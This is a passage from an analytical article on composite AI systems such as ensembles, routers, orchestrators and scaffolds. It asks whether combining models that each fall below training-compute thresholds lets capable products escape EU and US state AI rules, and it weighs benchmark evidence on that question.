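# Composite AI systems built from individually unregulated models and tools

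## Models, systems and the argument that rules miss combinations

A composite AI system is a product whose capability comes from two or more AI models, or from models joined to tools and control software. Such products are already in everyday use. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI, cites Claude Code and a product from the software firm ServiceNow as examples. Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, reads a codebase, edits files and runs commands. In the ServiceNow product, one AI program assigns work to several specialised ones.

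In the European Union and three American states, the heaviest duties on developers of general AI apply to individual models rather than the products built from them, and the main test for whether they apply is how much computation was used to train the model. A firm might therefore combine several models, each trained with too little computation to trigger the duties, into a product about as capable as the large models that lawmakers had in mind. Whether such a product escapes the rules depends a good deal on what counts as a model and what counts as a system.

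### The parts of a composite

A modern AI model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, and an architecture, which specifies the operations that use those numbers to turn an input into an output. To train the model, the developer runs data through it, measures how wrong the output is, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The total number of arithmetic operations is the model's training compute, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its rules for general AI models gives 10^23 FLOP, a one followed by 23 zeros, as the compute typically used to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. A trained model also uses compute whenever it answers a request. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the existing thresholds leave out this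 inference compute.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, or weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. With a closed model, customers send requests to the developer's computers, usually for a fee, and don't receive the weights.

Developers can use an existing model to make a new one. Fine-tuning continues an existing model's training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), this typically uses less than 1% of the original training compute. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which gives it some of the stronger model's abilities with far less computation than was used to train the stronger model.

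A model alone only turns inputs into outputs. To act, it needs tools, which are programs it can call, such as a search engine or an environment that runs code. It also needs a scaffold, the software that gives it those tools, a memory and a loop for working through many steps. For example, if the task is to find a bug, the scaffold sends the model the task and a list of tools. The model replies with a request to run a certain test. The scaffold runs the test, adds the result to the record and sends the whole record back. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished. Builders call a model working this way an agent. If the product contains several models, a router may send each request to one of them.

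### Where the model ends and the system begins

It is hard to say which components of a system belong to the model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 academic papers, selected from 896, and more than 80 definitions from governments, standards bodies and other organisations. It found 83 definitions of an AI system and related terms but only 43 of an AI model, many of which described a model merely as part of a system.

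Some of the confusion is historical, because many official definitions come, through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), from a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. In that book, a model is an agent's picture of the world. It lets the agent predict, say, that food in a closed fridge will go off, while another part of the program decides what to do about it. A language model now decides what to do itself. The OECD kept the word but broadened its meaning, and by 2024 a single OECD document described a model as a component, a representation of something, and a mapping from inputs to outputs.

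Sun and colleagues propose a narrower usage, in which a model consists of trained parameters and their architecture. A system consists of one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects these parts. The standing instructions a firm gives its chatbot therefore fall outside the model, as does a database the chatbot consults. A small trained add-on that adjusts a model's parameters falls inside. A filter that screens outputs could fall inside or outside, depending on whether it has trained parameters of its own.

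Their scheme's most important rule for composites concerns multiple trained parts. If the parts work together to produce a single inference, and none can produce it alone, they make up one model. A mixture-of-experts network, which contains many sub-networks and activates only a few for each piece of text, is therefore one model. Three separately published models behind a router are three models in one system, since each works without the others. A threshold that applies model by model would count all the training together for the first product and separately for the second, even if the two had a similar number of parameters and divided the work in broadly similar ways.

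Companies' own labels are little help in telling models from systems. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and a "system card" for GPT-4, and Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro covers safety filters that belong to the surrounding product. Sun and colleagues leave open whether the tools available to an agent are part of the system, which is a problem for anyone who wants to regulate agents as systems.

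EU law makes roughly the same distinction. A model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface, so the European Commission considers that an agent is normally a system containing at least one general-purpose AI model. The EU uses "general-purpose" for models that have significant generality and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks.

### The thresholds

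| Where | Training compute above | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 10^23 FLOP | Indicates a general-purpose AI model: documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of training data |
| EU | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of "systemic risk": in addition, model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity |
| California, New York, Illinois | 10^26 operations | "Frontier model": public disclosure about safety, with heavier duties for large developers |

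Both European thresholds allow exceptions. The lower one applies to models that generate language, or images or video from text, but a model below it may still qualify if it is general enough. The upper one creates a presumption that the developer can contest, and the European Commission can also designate a model that falls below it. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably pass the upper threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

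State requirements depend on the size of the firm as well as the size of the model. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a developer that exceeds the compute threshold in California's law and has more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a full framework for managing catastrophic risk, while one that exceeds only the compute threshold must provide a high-level transparency report. The law firm Davis Polk describes New York's compute threshold as identical to California's. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the law Illinois adopted in July 2026 as very similar in scope to the other two, but with independent audits added. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI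 Systems* counted only a handful of models above the threshold in mid-2026 and cited projections of about 30 in 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

"Frontier model" has a fixed legal meaning in these three states. In the argument that follows, the term has its general meaning of one of the most capable models of its time, regardless of training compute.

### The argument in four premises

1. The strictest duties attach to single models past a threshold. (See "Training compute as the trigger" and "Capability as the trigger".)
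2. Models below the threshold can be joined into something as capable as a model above it. (See "How models and tools are combined" and "What it means for a composite to match a frontier model".)
3. No other duty catches the whole. (See "Model and system in the EU AI Act", "Derived and combined models in California, New York and Illinois law" and "Services as the regulated object in China".)
4. Builders respond to this, and combine models because of it. (See "Whether builders combine models because of the rules".)

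Conclusion: capability that lawmakers meant to regulate appears outside the rules.

The first premise is close to a plain reading of the statutes, at least for duties that depend on how powerful a model is. Some lawmakers knew that their rules left out models that could become dangerous. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and may then need further legislation. That passage concerns small models on their own, though, and does not mention combinations of them.

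The argument depends mostly on its second premise. An early and careful version of that premise appears in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), which argues that certain techniques let developers raise a model's capabilities while using less training compute, and so perhaps avoid the duties. *Beyond Training* lists these techniques as fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing models, expanding a model, and using more computation than usual when the model answers. Most of them strengthen a single model. They show that training compute can understate what a model can do, a claim that is related to premise 2 but easier to establish.

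Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind give the fullest statement of the argument for combinations proper in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They argue that artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any task that people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of weaker agents with complementary skills. In their example, a group of agents produces a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts revenue and income figures from the filings, agent D runs code to analyse the trend, and A writes up the result.

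The example illustrates division of labour well, but it doesn't establish premise 2. Its agents differ mainly in their tools, and one strong model with the search engine, the document parser and the code environment might well write the same report alone. Premise 2 requires a composite of smaller models to keep up with a frontier model that has equally good tools, over a broad range of tasks. Tomašev and colleagues themselves note that a scaffold built for one domain can make an agent worse at others, and they present their framework as one for a future network of agents rather than for today's products.

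The third premise is most open to dispute in the EU, because the AI Act has a second set of rules that don't depend on training compute. The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Some uses are illegal, and sensitive ones, such as those in law enforcement, carry heavy requirements from December 2027. Systems outside the listed categories can be sold without meeting any requirements, and the European Commission cites an estimate that these would make up 85% of AI systems. The estimate dates from the drafting of the original proposal, so it is a rough guide at best, but it suggests that a general product with no sensitive purpose could fall outside both sets of rules.

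Ordinary law may still hold the person or firm that assembles a system responsible for the whole. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app built on another company's language model, of producing obscene material for profit. They argued that the ability to write such material was inherent in the model they had integrated. According to Sun and colleagues, the court looked instead at what the developers had done with instructions, safety settings and the design of the app. But this was a criminal penalty after the fact for one kind of output, which is much narrower than a duty to test a powerful system before release.

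The fourth premise is about motive. Tomašev and colleagues otherwise support the argument, but their account of why firms use groups of specialised agents counts against it. They say firms do so because a frontier model is too expensive for most tasks and a cheaper one is good enough, and they don't give regulation as a reason. Pistillo and Villalobos show that developers have an opportunity to avoid the rules, but not that anyone has taken it.

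If the first three premises hold and firms build such composites to save money, the conclusion still follows, so premise 4 is not necessary. Premise 4 does affect how the gap will change and how to close it. A gap that opens by accident will not necessarily widen when lawmakers tighten the model rules, and a rule against deliberate evasion would not close it.

### A test case

An example with fixed numbers helps show how each law treats a composite system. A hypothetical firm has annual revenue of $20 million and trains no large models. It combines the following parts into one product and sells access to it.

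| Part | Who trained it | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| First general model, open-weight | Another developer | 4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Second general model, open-weight | Another developer | 6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Third and largest general model, open-weight | Another developer | 8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Fine-tuning of the largest model | The firm | 10^24 FLOP |
| Narrow code-analysis model | Left open | 10^22 FLOP |
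| Router and code-execution tool | Not applicable | None counted |

Each general model is well above the lower EU figure and below the upper one. Together the three took 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is nearly double the upper EU figure and less than a fifth of the American one. Whether a law adds up the parts therefore matters in Europe, but in the three states the product would fall far short even if every part were counted. The sum is also a poor guide to capability, because three models that learned much the same things from much the same data will not necessarily perform like one model trained with their combined compute.

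The fine-tuning is deliberately heavy. It uses one-eighth of the largest model's original compute, far more than the usual 1% but less than the one-third at which the European Commission begins to treat whoever modifies a model as the provider of a new one. This brings the model's total compute to 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the 10^25 threshold. The firm's revenue is one twenty-fifth of the $500 million at which California's heavier duties begin.

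In variant B, the firm replaces the largest model, which it had fine-tuned itself, with paid access to another developer's closed model, trained using more than 10^26 operations. The two smaller general models, the code-analysis model, the router and the tool stay the same. The new model exceeds every threshold in the table, and its developer has duties for it. The firm cannot inspect the model's weights, but it alone decides what the model is connected to.

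## How models and tools are combined

The simplest composite systems return a single model's answer. Either several models answer the question and the system selects one of their answers, or a program chooses which model will answer. Such a system can be right only when at least one of its models is right. In layered ensembles, orchestrators and scaffolds, the parts build an answer together and may produce one that none of them would have produced alone.

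### Voting

An ensemble is a set of models, or of runs of one model, whose answers a program combines. The simplest method is a majority vote. Suppose three models each get 70% of questions right and make their mistakes independently. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. With enough such models, it would almost always be right.

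*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that real language models' mistakes can't be fully independent, because the models learn from much the same text and pick up common biases from it. If the three models gave identical answers to half of the questions and independent answers to the other half, the majority would be right 74.2% of the time. If they always gave identical answers, voting would be no more accurate than using one model.

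Adding voters helps less when the models' answers are correlated. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes as p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N for N models with accuracy p and average correlation ρ. As N grows, the variance shrinks to zero if the models are uncorrelated, but otherwise levels off at p(1 − p)ρ, so some risk that most of the models are wrong together always remains. The statistical model in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) can be used to estimate the size of this effect. It assumes that success on a question depends partly on a factor that all the AI models share. If that factor accounts for half of the variation, a majority vote among an unlimited number of models that are each right 70% of the time would be right about 77% of the time, slightly less often than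 a vote among three independent ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated among accurate models, which builders would most like to use, and among models that share a developer or base architecture. According to *Hidden Clones* (2026), n related models with correlation ρ count as only n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent models in a vote. Ten models with a correlation of 0.9 are therefore worth about 1.1 votes, but they still cast ten and can outvote nine unrelated models. A firm that fine-tuned one open-weight model in several ways and had the resulting models vote would probably gain little.

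A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best model in it. If one model is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, the majority is right only 79.2% of the time, even with independent errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports a case with both problems. Fifteen models answered questions on Colombian law, and when several got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. To use the best model instead of a vote, a builder needs test results that show which model that is.

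Voting works better when the wrong answers differ from one another. An open-ended maths problem has countless possible wrong answers, so a model that is right in only 30% of its runs will still give the right answer most often if no single wrong answer appears in more than 10%. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) uses this to explain how voting can succeed despite substantial correlation. It also notes that, over many runs of one model, the vote settles on that model's most common answer, so more runs don't help when that answer is wrong. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a gain of 17.9 percentage points on school maths problems from voting over runs of a single model, and later evidence that the gain shrinks as the model improves.

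All of this requires answers that can match. Two correct computer programs rarely do, and neither do two good essays.

### Repeated sampling with a checker

If a program can test answers, the product can have the model attempt the problem many times, with some randomness in each attempt, and keep the first answer that passes instead of taking a vote. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries.

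The formula applies to one problem at a time, so using it with an average success rate can be misleading. Suppose a model succeeds 10% of the time on half of the problems and never on the other half. Its average is still 5%, but 50 tries at each problem will solve just under half of them, and no number of tries will solve the other half.

Most sets of problems fall somewhere in between. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) measured coverage, the share of problems that a model solves at least once. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, solved 82.9% of a set of maths problems at least once in 100 tries and 98.44% in 10,000. But neither majority voting nor a reward model (a model trained to score answers) could reliably pick out the rare correct attempts, and the gap between coverage and the share of problems for which these methods chose a correct answer grew with the number of tries.

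The method therefore works only as well as its checker. A formal proof verifier accepts essentially no wrong proofs. But *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) stresses that for most coding and reasoning tasks, builders have only imperfect checkers, such as unit tests (small automatic tests of a program's behaviour) or another language model acting as judge.

Even a small error rate in the checker can make accepted answers unreliable. If a model succeeds 5% of the time, and the checker accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones, then about five right answers and nearly five wrong ones will pass in 100 attempts. An answer that passes is therefore right only about half the time, however many attempts the product makes. On a problem that the model can't solve at all, more attempts only raise the chance that at least one wrong answer passes, which reaches 92% after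 50 attempts.

Builders can use some of their computation for better checking instead of more attempts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify* (2026) chooses the models, the number of attempts, the number of checks and the pass mark together, within a single computation budget. Its calculation allows for a checker that repeats its own mistakes, since asking such a checker twice adds little information.

### Cascades and routers

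Builders use cascades and routers mainly to save money. A cascade sends each request to a cheap model, estimates whether the answer is good enough and, if it isn't, passes the request to an expensive model. If the models cost 1 and 20 per request and a quarter of requests are passed on, the average cost per request is 1 + 0.25 × 20 = 6, compared with 20 for always using the expensive model.

The effect on quality depends on which quarter of requests the cascade passes on. Suppose the cheap model gets 70% of requests right, and the expensive model gets all of those right plus two-thirds of the remainder, for a total of 90%. A cascade that passed on requests at random would be right 75% of the time. One that passed on 20 of the 30 failures in every 100 requests, along with five correct answers, would be right about 83% of the time. Spotting failures again requires checking answers, and a confident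 wrong answer can look much like a right one.

A router picks a model before any of them has answered. Only one model has to run, but the router has less information than a cascade, which checks one model's answer before deciding whether to call another. *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (2024) combines the two methods in a single framework.

A router returns the answer of whichever model it picks, so its chance of getting a question right can't exceed that of the best available model for that question. Over many questions, it can still outscore every model in its pool if the models are good at different things. If one model scores 90% on law and 70% on maths, and another has the opposite scores, each averages 80% on an even mix, while a router that recognises the subject averages 90%.

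Whether real models differ this usefully is in dispute. Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, tested six commercial routers in 14 settings on questions from eight categories, including coding, maths and office work. They compared each router with a baseline that chose at random between two well-chosen models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5, with the odds set so that its average cost matched the router's. No router beat the baseline, and one scored more than ten percentage points lower.

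Many of the routers had too many mediocre models to choose from, and their choices had little to do with how hard a question was. But Wang and colleagues also show that sending the hardest questions to the strongest model isn't the most efficient policy. They model the chance that an AI model of ability θ solves a question of difficulty d as σ(θ − d), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If a strong model has ability 2 and a weak one has ability 0, their chances on a question of difficulty 1 are 73% and 27%, so using the strong model adds 46 percentage points. At difficulty 4, their chances are 12% and 2%, so it adds only 10, because both will probably fail.

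Even the router they designed to follow difficulty did no better than random choice. They found specialisation among models too weak to exploit, and concluded that a good pair of models leaves little for a router to improve. Their test covered single questions rather than long tasks, and they work at a company, Fastino Labs, so it would be good for an outside group to repeat it. If the result holds, a router over models below a compute threshold will perform roughly like the best of those models.

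### GPT-5 and later routed products

The best-known routed product is GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (7 August 2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a deeper reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them in real time. The choice depends on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on records of when users switched models, which answers they preferred and how often answers were correct. Once a user reached a usage limit, smaller versions of the two models took over.

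GPT-5 was one system with several models in it, by Sun and colleagues' definition. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) argues that the way OpenAI presented the product made it unclear what "the model" was. OpenAI classified the parts individually for safety, and treated the reasoning model as highly capable in biology and chemistry. It also sold a "pro" setting, which uses extra computation on the same model in parallel. OpenAI did not rerun its safety evaluations in that setting because it considered the ordinary results a strong proxy. That seems a reasonable assumption about whether the model refuses harmful requests, but a less safe one about what the model can do, since the extra computation is meant to produce better answers.

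OpenAI said at the launch that it planned to merge these abilities into a single model, and its products have since moved away from automatic routing, though unevenly. In December 2025 it removed automatic switching to the reasoning model for free users and subscribers to its cheaper Go plan, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. In 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* still described a fast model that could pass a request to a reasoning model unless the user turned this off. With GPT-6, OpenAI lets users choose how much ChatGPT thinks, but they can't tell from this setting whether ChatGPT is using one model or several.

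Routing between different companies' models has become an ordinary cloud service. Microsoft's *Model router in Foundry Models*, from November 2026, describes a router that chooses among more than 40 models from makers including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta. It first removes the models that can't serve the request, for example because they don't accept images. It then estimates how well each remaining model would answer and picks one according to the customer's preference for quality, cost or a balance of the two. When an agent calls a model dozens of times per task, the router can choose again at every call, although it may stay with the previous model to reuse text that the model has already processed. Each response includes the name of the model that produced it.

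Wang and colleagues' tests included an earlier version of this router. It scored 2.2 points below their random baseline when set for quality and 8.4 points below when set for balance. A rival router from the internet company Cloudflare succeeds ten points less often than Claude Opus 5.5 at a third of the cost, according to Cloudflare's own figures, as reported in InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026).

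### Layered ensembles

In a layered ensemble, models read each other's drafts. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) set out the standard design. Several models in a first layer answer the user's question. Each model in the second layer receives the question, all the first-layer answers, and an instruction to synthesise them into one better response. Further layers repeat this, and the last contains a single model, whose output goes to the user. If x₁ is the question and Aᵢ,ⱼ is the j-th model in layer i, the input to the next layer is

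xᵢ₊₁ = ⊕[Aᵢ,₁(xᵢ), …, Aᵢ,ₙ(xᵢ)] + x₁

where ⊕ stands for collecting the answers under the instruction to synthesise them, and + for joining texts. A design with layers of three, three and one takes seven model calls per question. It needs no training and no access to anyone's weights, so a builder can use closed models.

Unlike a router, the last model can take a correct figure from one draft and a sound argument from another, but only if it recognises them. *VeriMoA* (2025), which adapts the design to writing hardware code, reports that good solutions can disappear between layers because a later model invents something or combines the drafts badly.

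It isn't clear that the models need to be different. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) proposes Self-MoA, which takes several drafts from the single best model and has a model synthesise them. A mix of models produces more varied drafts, but the weaker models lower the average quality, which seems to matter more than variety. *VeriMoA* cites an analysis that found performance more closely correlated with the quality of the drafts than with their diversity. Where Self-MoA does as well as a mix of models, the improvement comes from spending more inference compute on one good model rather than from combining different skills.

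### Orchestrators

An orchestrator is a model that divides a task and assigns the pieces to other models. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions of a commercial orchestrator. Fugu-Ultra, the more elaborate version, writes a plan of up to five steps. For each step it specifies a subtask in ordinary language, the model that will do it, and the earlier results that model may see. It restricts what each model sees because, when models could see everything, the first one to act set the direction and the others followed. During training, a plan scored zero if the software couldn't read it, half a point if it led to a wrong answer, and a full point if it led to a right one.

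The plain version, Fugu, is a router that picks one model per input. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repair, it scored ten points below Claude Opus 4.8, a model it could have picked every time. But in a long task, Fugu picks again at each turn. On a test of command-line work, it alternated between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, switching to Claude at difficult points in the debugging, and did better than either model alone. The ceiling on routers therefore applies to each call, not to a whole task made up of many calls.

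Sakana AI built Fugu on the view that leading models increasingly specialise, which is hard to reconcile with what Wang and colleagues found. Part of the explanation may be that models differ more on pieces of a problem than on whole questions. *SciOrch* (2026) trained an orchestrator for science questions and compared the model it called most with the model that scored best alone. These were the same model in six of nine disciplines. In the other three, the orchestrator relied on a model that wasn't the best at answering whole questions but could still be the best at a smaller task, such as reading a figure.

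An orchestrator has to match each task to a model or tool that is good at it, and a strong general model doesn't necessarily do this well. When GPT-5 acted as orchestrator in *ToolOrchestra* (2025), its results got worse because it often gave the work to the smaller GPT-5-mini. A trained orchestrator with only 8 billion parameters spread its calls more evenly and scored about 37% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields.

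Most of the capability behind that result evidently came from the larger models that the small model could call. These included GPT-5, which scored 35.1% with tools and no orchestrator. Another model with 8 billion parameters scored 4.7% with only basic tools. Fugu-Ultra also draws on leading models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Both products are closer to variant B of the test case, which has paid access to a closed model, than to the original version.

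Developers might avoid this dependence by using narrow specialist models. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) argues for orchestrating many of them, so that a small developer could contribute a model that excels at one skill without matching a large general model. It concedes that many specialists will, for now, be derived from foundation models, the large general models that other developers adapt. A builder who uses these derivatives still relies on someone else's large training run.

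### Scaffolds and tools

In a scaffold, tools such as a calculator or a database replace steps that a language model does unreliably. The model can also use the result of each tool call to check whether its last step worked, which can make long tasks much more reliable. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and one failure ruins the task, a 20-step task succeeds only 36% of the time. If a test catches every failure and the model gets one more independent try at a failed step, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and the task succeeds 95% of the time.

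Sakana AI credits scaffolds such as Claude Code with much of the recent progress in software engineering, and argues that capability belongs to the scaffold as well as the model. Scaffolds suit software particularly well because they can run a program and read its errors within seconds, while many other tasks provide no such feedback. The model must also choose a sensible next step and understand the result. The small model with basic tools scored 4.7%, which shows how little tools help a model that can't do this.

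### Where combining helps most

Combining models helps most where answers are easy to check and the parts make different mistakes, and least where no part can do the key step. If every part's success rate p on that step is zero, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, 1 − (1 − p)^k, is also zero for any k, and a router or a vote has no right answer to choose. An orchestrator can sometimes avoid the problem by splitting the step into easier ones, but only if some model can work out how to split it.

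The test case should therefore do far better at some jobs, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software, than at others, such as predicting which of several research programmes will pay off. To find a flaw, its three general models can propose hundreds of candidates, the code-analysis model can rank them, and the code-execution tool can test them, so a success rate of a few per cent per attempt may be enough. When it predicts which research programme will pay off, it can't check its answer by running code, and its three general models may well agree on a wrong one.

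This unevenness affects which risks a composite of smaller models could raise. Software can try thousands of suggested attacks on a test machine, discard the bad ones, and find out almost at once whether any work. It can't sort through suggestions for new ways to make a dangerous pathogen like this, because testing them takes laboratory work. Such composites will therefore probably catch up with frontier models sooner in hacking than in biology.

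## What it means for a composite to match a frontier model

Companies that sell composite products often announce that they match the leading models. A composite might match a frontier model in any of four senses:

- on one benchmark, meaning one fixed set of test problems
- across a broad set of benchmarks
- on the hardest tasks, which only the leading models can do at all
- at equal cost, so that the same money buys an equally good result from either

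A composite can score close to a frontier model on a benchmark while solving far fewer of the hardest problems. Suppose a benchmark has 90 routine problems and 10 very hard ones. A frontier model that solves all the routine problems and six of the hard ones scores 96%, while a composite that solves all the routine problems and one hard one scores 91%. The scores differ by only five points, but the frontier model solves six times as many of the hard problems. Comparisons can also mislead when the composite gets more attempts. A composite that makes 50 attempts at each problem may catch up with a frontier model that makes one, but the frontier model could also make 50.

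Premise 2 requires a composite that contains no frontier model to match one across a broad set of tasks. If the composite does contain a frontier model, a good score shows that combining can improve on such a model, which is a different claim. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so usually the best available check is whether any component was among the leading models of its time. Checking whether the components are open-weight isn't enough, because developers can publish the weights of very large models too.

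### Mixtures of open models

An early result looked like good evidence for premise 2. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* built a layered ensemble from six open-weight models, none of them a frontier model, and tested it mainly on AlpacaEval 2.0. In this benchmark, an evaluator based on GPT-4 compares each answer with one written by GPT-4 and picks the better one. A lighter two-layer version scored 1.8% higher than GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, and was more cost-effective. The ensemble therefore matched a frontier model on one benchmark, arguably at equal cost.

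The benchmark was a poor measure of frontier capability. In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, a two-layer mix of the same six models won 59.1% of its comparisons, while the best of the six won 53.1% alone. Six drafts from that best model, merged by the same final model, won 65.7%. The Princeton team then tested a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, which another group had trained to write answers that judges prefer. It won 78.5% when it merged four of its own drafts. Even alone it won 76.7%, more than 17 points above the six-model mix, though it was not a frontier model.

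The Princeton team also used tests with definite right answers. It took three small models, one each specialised in general knowledge, code and maths, and tried 13 mixtures of their drafts. On every test, combining six drafts from the specialist in that subject beat all 13 mixtures. In code and maths, even the best mixtures scored below the specialist working alone, with 47.0% against 49.5% in code and 67.6% against 69.6% in maths. Mixing beat the best single model only in general knowledge, by 68.9% to 66.2%.

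This comparison is a little unfair to mixtures, because it relies on someone knowing which specialist suits each test. The team therefore also combined the three subjects into one test, where a mixture should do well. Two of the mixtures did better, by 0.17% and 0.35%.

### Composites with a frontier model inside

The small trained orchestrator in *ToolOrchestra*, a project led by NVIDIA, beat GPT-5 on three benchmarks, but GPT-5 was one of the models it could call. The researchers also ran it with a different set of models that included Claude Opus 4.1 but not GPT-5. Comparing the two runs gives some idea of how much a composite's performance depends on its strongest component.

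| Setup | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Average cost (US cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with basic tools | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 |
| Orchestrator that can call GPT-5 | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with basic tools | 19.8 | 63.5 | 46.0 | 76.2 |
| Orchestrator that can call Opus 4.1 but not GPT-5 | 22.0 | 73.8 | 48.8 | 34.8 |

FRAMES consists of factual questions, and τ²-Bench tests whether a model calls software functions correctly. The costs are averages over the first two benchmarks.

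When it could call GPT-5, the orchestrator scored 2 to 2.5 points higher than GPT-5 alone, at less than a third of the cost. On τ²-Bench, it called GPT-5 in only about 40% of its steps. This is a strong result in the equal-cost sense. Its lead in scores is less certain, because OpenAI reports 84.2 for GPT-5 on τ²-Bench, which would put the composite behind. The researchers couldn't reproduce that figure and used their own measurement.

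Without GPT-5, the orchestrator scored 15 points lower on Humanity's Last Exam and 31 points lower on τ²-Bench. On both tests, it again finished a little above its strongest component, but far below GPT-5. It had not been trained with the second set of models, and such training might have improved its scores somewhat. On FRAMES, however, it scored ten points higher than Opus 4.1 and matched GPT-5, perhaps because finding facts depends more on searching well than on having the strongest model.

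Sakana AI has the broadest set of scores. Its orchestrator Fugu-Ultra came out in June 2026 and calls leading models that were publicly available at the time. Across the 11 benchmarks Sakana AI reports, Fugu-Ultra averages 74.4, while GPT-5.5, the component with the highest average, scores 70.5. Against the best component on each benchmark, Fugu-Ultra is ahead on seven, level on one and behind on three. Its largest leads, of four to five points, are in programming and command-line work. On Humanity's Last Exam, it scores 50.0 to Claude Opus 4.8's 49.8. Sakana AI ran Fugu-Ultra itself but took the single models' scores from their developers where it could, so differences in test conditions could account for some of the gaps.

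Sakana AI also said Fugu-Ultra matched two stronger Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos Preview, which were not publicly available and so were not among its components. If that's right, a combination of several leading models can match a better one. The result doesn't show what a composite of much weaker models could do.

Fugu-Ultra's successors seem to come closer to that. Sakana AI's *Announcing Fugu-Ultra v1.1 and Claude Code interface for Fugu*, from July 2026, reports that version 1.1 beat Fable 5 on complex coding and reasoning tasks without calling it, and credits the gain to "the latest frontier models". Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2*, from September 2026, describes version 2 as a pool of "open and specialized models" that doesn't rely on individual proprietary frontier models. Version 2 had the best or joint-best score on five of eight benchmarks, one of them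 Sakana AI's own. On a chart-reading test, it scored 48.3 to Fable 5's 29.5.

The announcement names three models outside version 2's pool (Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6-Astra) but doesn't list the models in it. "Not relying on individual frontier models" could mean that the pool has no frontier models, or that it has several and could do without any one of them. Only the first reading would support premise 2.

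Fugu Max, announced at the same time, uses more open-weight models and aims for low cost. It had the best overall score on six benchmarks among models in a similar price range. Sakana AI claims only that it is "within striking distance" of the strongest models, at between a half and a sixth of the cost. Its price per token (a token is a short piece of text) is an imperfect guide to cost, because a composite may use more or fewer tokens than a single model on the same job.

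In most of these experiments, a composite scored a few points more than its best component. Whether a composite of smaller models can match a frontier model therefore depends mainly on how far behind its best component is. Sakana AI compares its gains in programming to the gains from a new generation of models, so a pool one generation behind might catch up on similar tasks. But the owner of the frontier model can use the same methods, and would then probably be ahead again.

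### Teams against single agents

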